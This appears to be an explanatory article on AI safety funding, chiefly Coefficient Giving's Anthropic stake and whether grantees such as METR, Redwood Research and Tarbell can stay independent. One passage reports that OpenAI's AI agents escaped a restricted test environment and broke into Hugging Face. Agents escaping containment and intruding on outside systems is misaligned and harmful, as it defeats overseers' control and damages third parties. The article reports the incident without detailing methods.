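Bass thinks safety groups exaggerate the dangers of AI, while *Who Funds the Watchdogs* raises the concern that they will say too little about Anthropic. Both could be true if the groups exaggerate the general danger but go easy on Anthropic. Bass's theory is very hard to test, though, because a frightening report about Claude would count as hype and a reassuring one would count as a favor to Anthropic, so either could be taken as support for it.

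### Who pays METR and Redwood Research?

The payroll claim is wrong if Bass meant it literally. METR says it has not accepted payment from AI labs for running evaluations. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

METR doesn't seem to depend much on Coefficient Giving either. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR has since deliberately sought other funders. Its donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual AI safety network. Bass's main point is about money that goes from Good Ventures to METR through other organizations. Some may well reach METR this way, but the argument is strong only if that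 money makes up a large part of METR's budget.

METR's rules would still allow some of what critics fear. They cover AI companies but not foundations that own shares in them. METR has also said it is open to donations from lab employees who are not senior decision-makers, as long as their money makes up less than half of its funding. Anthropic's newly rich staff could therefore supply nearly half of METR's budget under that rule. METR says it has generally kept to much tighter limits in practice.

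Besides money, METR faces pressure from AI companies, which give it free access to their models though no law requires them to. An evaluator that upset Anthropic could lose access to its next model, which is a more immediate threat than a fall in the value of a distant donor's shares. METR acknowledges the free access as one of its conflicting incentives, and this incentive would remain even if METR replaced Coefficient Giving's money.

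Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave, depends much more on Coefficient Giving. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* presents the drop as a sign that the field's funding is fragile, but acknowledges that one grant may have ended before the next began. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for more than two years at that rate.

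In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That was more than 12 times Redwood's 2024 spending and almost one and a half times the roughly $25 million it had previously received from Open Philanthropy. Redwood's tiny revenue in 2024 therefore doesn't show that the funder abandoned or punished it. A grant this large also means Redwood has a lot to lose if it falls out with one funder.

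The best-known investigation by Redwood and METR was of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers, who spent six days at its offices. If Redwood's funder has an interest in Anthropic's shares, Redwood could be too hard on OpenAI as well as too lenient towards Anthropic, though nobody has shown that it was too hard on OpenAI in this case.

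Anthropic has recognized part of the problem. Its February 2026 policy recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that depends on such donations might meet the requirement because it owns no Anthropic shares, but it would still lose funding if the shares fell in value.

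Transformer found that other groups that might receive this money have very different rules. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, three nonprofits that work on AI risk, have not published policies on donations from lab employees. The Tarbell Center refuses money from the companies that build the most advanced AI and from their employees. However, Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its strict rule still allows the kind of indirect tie that Bass objects to.

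### Has anyone softened a finding?

Neither *Who Funds the Watchdogs* nor Bass's main post identifies a finding that an evaluator softened to please Coefficient Giving or Anthropic. This is a real weakness in the case against the evaluators, although outsiders rarely see draft reports or learn which tests researchers decided not to run.

There is some evidence that organizations funded by Anthropic's investors can still criticize the company. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on their safety practices, has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first big investment round, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects including the ratings.

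SaferAI still consistently ranks Anthropic first. Anthropic may deserve that, but a biased rater could also lower a company's score and keep it ahead of its competitors. Comparing SaferAI's ranking with those of groups that have no financial connection to the industry would be one way to check. SaferAI is also Tallinn's grantee, so its record is weak evidence of how Coefficient Giving treats its own grantees.

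Transformer is a closer test of whether Coefficient Giving's money buys silence about Anthropic. It quoted Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accusing Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", and disclosed in the same article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. This is evidence against the idea that the money buys silence, though one article can't prove that every grantee feels equally free to publish such criticism.

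The critics' main concern is whether an evaluator could risk publishing a very damaging result, so the fact that no one is known to have been harmed doesn't fully answer them. Because no publicly known finding has yet been serious enough to threaten Anthropic's value, the evidence so far is mostly about how evaluators behave when their funders have little at stake.

### When Anthropic's shares fall

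Moskovitz and Tuna gave up a personal profit when they donated their shares, but the nonprofit that received them still gains or loses as the price moves. On Bass's figure of $7.7 billion, an 80% fall in the share price would eliminate about $6.2 billion that could have gone to grants, or about six years of Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending at the 2026 rate.

If a damaging safety report cut the price by 1%, the stake would lose $77 million, about twice the size of Redwood's grant. The funder could therefore easily lose more from a report than it spent on the work behind it. Most reports would have no such effect, and a single evaluator would bear only a tiny part of the loss.

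The usual ways of handling a conflict of interest don't help much here. A grant investigator who is married to someone at Anthropic can hand the case to a colleague, but if the organization's main source of money has an interest in Anthropic, the colleague has that conflict too.

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so a crash in those valuations would cut the money for checking AI systems just when they most needed checking. That would be true if the crash followed a serious accident. If the shares fell because AI progress had stalled, the field might need less money than before. The first case is more worrying, and a funder can prepare for it by keeping enough money in other investments.

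Moskovitz has criticized Anthropic publicly, even at the risk of lowering its share price. On the day of the listing, he told The New York Times that he and Tuna had "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing". He said AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing".

This is good evidence against the idea that the couple use their influence to promote Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about the evaluators, who did not make the statement and may be less free to annoy a funder than the funder is to annoy a company. An industry-wide slowdown might also leave Anthropic's lead intact, so a shareholder risks less money by calling for one than by asking Anthropic to stop alone.

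Selling the shares and spreading the money across other investments would do more to answer the critics. Selling was difficult while Anthropic was private, and restrictions on early sales may still apply. But until the couple name the nonprofit, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it has sold any shares.

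## What it funds, what it refuses and how grantees depend on it

Coefficient Giving's grantees depend on both how much money Moskovitz and Tuna have and what they are willing to fund. Critics say this gives the organization too much power over the field. If it refuses to fund work that no other donor can afford, that work may stop. Researchers who know roughly what the funder likes may also change their plans or keep quiet in public without anyone asking them to.

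Projects that close for lack of money are fairly easy to find, but self-censorship is much harder to detect. Good evidence of it might come from a confidential survey of grantees or a list of rejected applications with the reasons, but neither seems to be public. Most of what outsiders know comes from one withdrawal of funding in 2024 and from forum arguments between people who know the organization well.

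### The 2024 withdrawal

When Good Ventures dropped a handful of sub-causes in 2024, Berger apologized to the grantees who lost their funding. He called the change a "negative surprise" and said Open Philanthropy should have done more to anticipate it. The cuts were minor for the foundation, but some very small fields relied on that money.

Berger did not publish a list. His one example was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. Good Ventures would not let staff start funding it. Readers put together their own list from what they had heard, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

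Moskovitz explained the decision in the discussion under Berger's announcement. His comments now appear anonymously, but the people replying address him by name. He wrote that controversial grants used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were all scarcer than money. In 2019 Good Ventures funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, then San Francisco's district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but he said many people in the city still blamed him.

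He thought digital minds research was worth doing, but worried that it would make AI safety look like a fear of machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He wanted another donor to fund and defend it.

A donor is entitled to make that choice, but researchers had no other donor of similar size to turn to. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants case by case. This helps new applicants but does much less for people who had already left the field.

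### Does reputation decide grants?

In 2024, Oliver Habryka set out the harshest version of the criticism. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, and has a stake because Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support. He also warned that he was partly speculating.

Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. A policy group that wanted to talk to conservatives would therefore risk its funding, and most would avoid doing so. He also thought that people who said strange or controversial things got less and less money without hearing why, because announcing such a rule would embarrass the funder.

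According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a podcast, Habryka said that staff and donors communicated so poorly that a grant now had to be *obviously* safe for the donors' reputation. Staff might be able to show that an odd-looking project carried little risk, but they would stop proposing such projects if they rarely got the chance. Open Philanthropy sent a written response but declined to take part in the recording.

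Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that his decisions were having a "chilling effect", though he said he had not intended one and would try to reduce it. He refused to discuss individual decisions because critics would use the details against him, and wrote that he would "choose to be less legible instead". This largely confirms the complaint about unclear limits. But he objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations, saying he also didn't want to pay for things he disagreed with.

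The political charge is more doubtful. Muehlhauser answered it in late 2024 in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He confirmed that Good Ventures had ruled out funding "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", without saying which kinds, but wrote that this was far from what Habryka had described. He said his team recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but that after years of looking it had found only a few proposals good enough to recommend.

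Muehlhauser's original post did not mention Good Ventures' reluctance, and he confirmed it only after a reader asked. That reluctance could also partly explain the shortage of good proposals, because fewer people will start a conservative AI policy group if they expect the largest donor to turn them down. A count of the proposals his team received and funded would help settle this.

In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone answered the charge with "This is false" and gave no evidence. The person defending the charge cited private conversations with people at Open Philanthropy or close to it, so outsiders can't check either claim.

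Habryka also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. But Redwood won its large grant in November 2025, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Habryka expected Good Ventures to keep providing at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Its share in 2025 was roughly 80%, although he was discounting money that other donors would have given anyway.

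### Too few grantmakers, or too few good projects?

One reader offered Habryka a simpler explanation for the refusals. Open Philanthropy's website listed only two people who made technical AI safety grants, and the field outside AI companies was so small that there might not be much worth funding. The reader called this an impression. Habryka agreed that the organization's technical grantmaking had been limited, but replied that Open Philanthropy was still by far the field's biggest funder.

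Open Philanthropy's statements support the point about staff. In *New roles on my team*, the head of its technical AI safety team described all the teams working on catastrophic risks as "heavily capacity constrained" and thought the technical team was more constrained than the others. Muehlhauser has also blamed the staff shortage for some grantees' funding gaps, because a group may have to wait for a renewal or may find new uses for money soon after its last grant. Some groups could also make good use of more money, but not good enough to justify funding them over the alternatives.

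The claim that there was little worth funding is weaker. Grants for technical safety research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Some of that growth probably reflects new organizations and better AI models to study, but good opportunities are unlikely to have multiplied that fast, so some had probably gone unfunded before.

Grantmakers may also turn down good research because they don't understand it well enough. A critic of the technical grants later had three calls with Coefficient Giving and concluded that it was able to fund the work wanted by people worried about the hardest parts of alignment. The critic thought it mostly didn't fund that work, because few of its grantmakers understood those problems in enough detail.

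These explanations call for different remedies. More staff would shorten the queue, and staff with deeper technical knowledge might choose differently, but neither would change what the donors dislike. Muehlhauser wrote that most guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy turned something down were wrong. He may be right, but people will keep guessing if the organization rarely gives its reasons.

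### How thin evidence misleads

Little is public even about the grants that Open Philanthropy approved. Its write-up of a $10.7 million grant to Redwood in 2022 was two sentences long. Readers have to rely on names, amounts and gossip to work out why one group got money and another didn't.

*Criticism Thread*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed four technical alignment organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area that had received substantial funding, and alleged that leaders of three of them had romantic ties to Open Philanthropy grantmakers. The post concluded that close connections to the staff seemed "almost necessary" for getting money, and that living in the Bay Area was required.

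A commenter then listed Open Philanthropy's public technical grants of $1 million or more from 2021 and 2022 and added the much smaller amount that went to the Alignment Research Center, one of the four.

| Recipient | Amount | Alleged romantic tie |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $20.1 million | Yes |
| Professors at many universities | $14.4 million | No |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | $11.3 million | No |
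| Aleksander Madry at MIT | $1.4 million | No |
| Hofvarpnir Studios | $1.4 million | No |
| A separate collaboration with CHAI | $1.1 million | No |
| SERI MATS, a training program | $1 million | Yes |
| Alignment Research Center | $0.3 million | Yes |

More than half of the money went to recipients for whom the post alleged no such tie, so a tie was clearly not necessary to get funding. Grants to professors at many universities also contradict the claim about the Bay Area. The post also gave the impression that Open Philanthropy had funded Anthropic, but commenters corrected this, and no public grant shows that it did.

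But by the same figures, the three organizations that allegedly had ties still received about 42% of the money. Another commenter pointed out that this wouldn't show favoritism. People who work on alignment tend to meet each other, and they also apply to the main funder of alignment research, so ties and grants would go together even if the ties had no influence. Testing for favoritism would require comparing applicants of similar quality with and without ties, including those Open Philanthropy rejected, and only Open Philanthropy has that information.

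In another case, a forum user accused Open Philanthropy of breaking a promise by cutting an approved grant to an AI safety project when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also offered money. The user later withdrew that accusation and apologized for getting the order of events wrong. The SFF's $200,000 had arrived while Open Philanthropy was still considering the application. Open Philanthropy then approved the lower of the project's proposed budgets, minus $200,000.

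The corrected story still describes a real problem. If Open Philanthropy would have paid for the whole lower budget without SFF's grant, that grant added nothing to the project's income and only saved Open Philanthropy $200,000. The grantee regretted not making clear that the SFF money could also pay for other work. An Open Philanthropy employee, who could not identify the case, agreed that it is bad practice for a funder to agree to a grant and then reduce it by the full amount another funder gives.

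Habryka described a rule he had used to avoid this when recommending grants himself. If one funder thinks a project's budget should be *A* and another thinks it should be *B*, each pays half of its own figure, so the project gets (*A* + *B*)/2. Suppose Open Philanthropy favors $1 million and SFF favors $1.4 million. They pay $500,000 and $700,000, and the project gets $1.2 million. If Open Philanthropy instead subtracts every dollar that SFF gives, the total stays at $1 million until SFF has paid for all of it.

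Full offsetting gives other donors a reason to avoid funding anything Open Philanthropy might fund, which would make the field more dependent on it. But it is sometimes harmless. Another researcher whose grant was reduced in the same way thought this was extremely reasonable, since he had no use for the extra money.

Staff can also be wrong about whom Open Philanthropy has funded. To show that grantees were free to criticize AI companies, Muehlhauser posted examples a colleague had collected. They included two writers from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. When a reader questioned this, Muehlhauser confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect.

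### Grants for policy and journalism

People outside the AI safety movement are often more troubled by what Coefficient Giving funds than by what it refuses. They argue that its money puts people who exaggerate the dangers of AI into government offices and newsrooms, and that the resulting alarm leads to unnecessary regulation.

In Washington, much of this criticism concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Good Ventures grantee that places technology fellows in government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared the fellows would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing and encourage licensing rules that protected the largest companies.

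Muehlhauser replied to this kind of criticism in general terms. He described his colleagues as "big fans of technological progress" and mentioned their support for scientific research and innovation policy. But he classed superhuman AI with nuclear weapons and synthetic pathogens as a technology too dangerous to develop without strict precautions. He said his organization's AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies and instead paid a wide range of people, who often disagreed, to develop and debate ideas.

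He also openly favored substantial regulation of the leading AI companies and said that grantees regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies opposed. That is a good answer to the charge of protecting the companies, but it does less to answer people who don't want the regulation at all. Horizon's fellows could also influence policy without lobbying if most of them arrived with similar views about which risks matter.

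The dispute over journalism has a clearer test case in the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to spend several months in newsrooms covering AI. In late 2025, one of its fellows at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter but did not object to the reporting. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes a further passage from Tani's article, in which OpenAI's representatives noted that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the NBC story, also funds Tarbell.

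NBC had disclosed that tie, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The tie was also small. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in its database of AI safety grants, records $150,000 from the Future of Life Institute, less than 1% of Tarbell's $26 million in funding, and $23.1 million, or 89%, from Coefficient Giving. A disclosure that covers only the donors mentioned in a story could therefore omit the donor Tarbell depends on most.

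Tarbell's influence is about to grow. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tarbell pledged $10 million for AI coverage by the end of 2027, starting with $480,000 for an NPR video podcast. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that one firewall separates donors from Tarbell's work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms it pays. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarizes the safeguards: Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000, its fellows control their own reporting, and it asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Kevin Roose, one of the podcast's hosts, said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with his co-host's publication.

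These rules make it harder for a donor to change a story, but donors can still affect which stories get written. Tarbell's priorities include the leading AI companies and their influence on politics and regulation. Those are good subjects for journalism, and AI safety donors also want people to read about them. To show that the money leads to exaggeration, a critic could compare stories by Tarbell's fellows with stories by other reporters at the same outlets. None of the reporting on Tarbell includes such a comparison.

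Some people inside the movement think Open Philanthropy did too little to raise the alarm. One of them, a milder critic than Habryka, wrote in a 2024 comment that it had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain the risks plainly to policymakers, because it thought the messengers were too inexperienced. The commenter did not identify any of these efforts and thought the blocking had become less severe. The commenter also described pressure on grantees to check with others before speaking out.

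Both complaints could be right, if Open Philanthropy paid for warnings from experts with policy experience while discouraging blunter ones from everyone else. Muehlhauser has defended blunt warnings, writing that people who think superintelligence would kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly". He shares the fear himself. His own reasoning leads him to think that superintelligence probably would kill or disempower nearly everyone if built under anything like current conditions, although he is less sure when he considers other people's views.

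### Do bigger grants help?

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant was slightly more than Coefficient Giving gave to all technical safety research in 2025. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment, along with careful experiments.

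The grant is good evidence against the criticism that Coefficient Giving is too timid or too slow to back ambitious research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the process took six weeks from the first conversation. But the grant does little to answer Habryka, whose main complaint was about work that might embarrass the donors, because mathematical research by a well-known scientist is unlikely to embarrass them.

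The grant also makes Resolution very dependent on Coefficient Giving, its only funder for now. $52 million of the $160 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant would be hard to replace. Manifund notes that Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026 and SFF $20 million to $40 million. Even if both gave Resolution everything, the total would be less than $160 million, although the grant probably covers more than one year.

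A large grant can also protect a grantee. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years, so it could displease its funder this year and still pay its staff next year. But Epoch is also roughly tripling its capacity, so it will need far more money when the grant ends. Coefficient Giving is proud that its grantmakers encouraged Epoch and Redwood to propose bigger plans. Critics worry about this kind of influence, though here the funder used it to offer more money, and both groups may have wanted to grow anyway.

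New groups are likely to start in the same position as Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Some of these projects might never exist without the funder's help, but their founders will have a strong reason to choose problems that its staff consider critical.

Letting other people choose some of the grants would reduce this influence. Resolution will pass on a small part of its money to outside researchers and shared services. Moskovitz once suggested going much further and giving a lump sum to an independent group that would make its own decisions, but colleagues persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for the results. His personal donations to SFF are a step in that direction, because different people recommend SFF's grants.

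Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once its research has produced results. But an organization with several funders may still depend mostly on one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the nonprofit's main supporters for 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) records a single grant of $28.7 million from Coefficient Giving that September. If both figures are right and cover the same commitments, Coefficient Giving supplied as much as 95% of the money.
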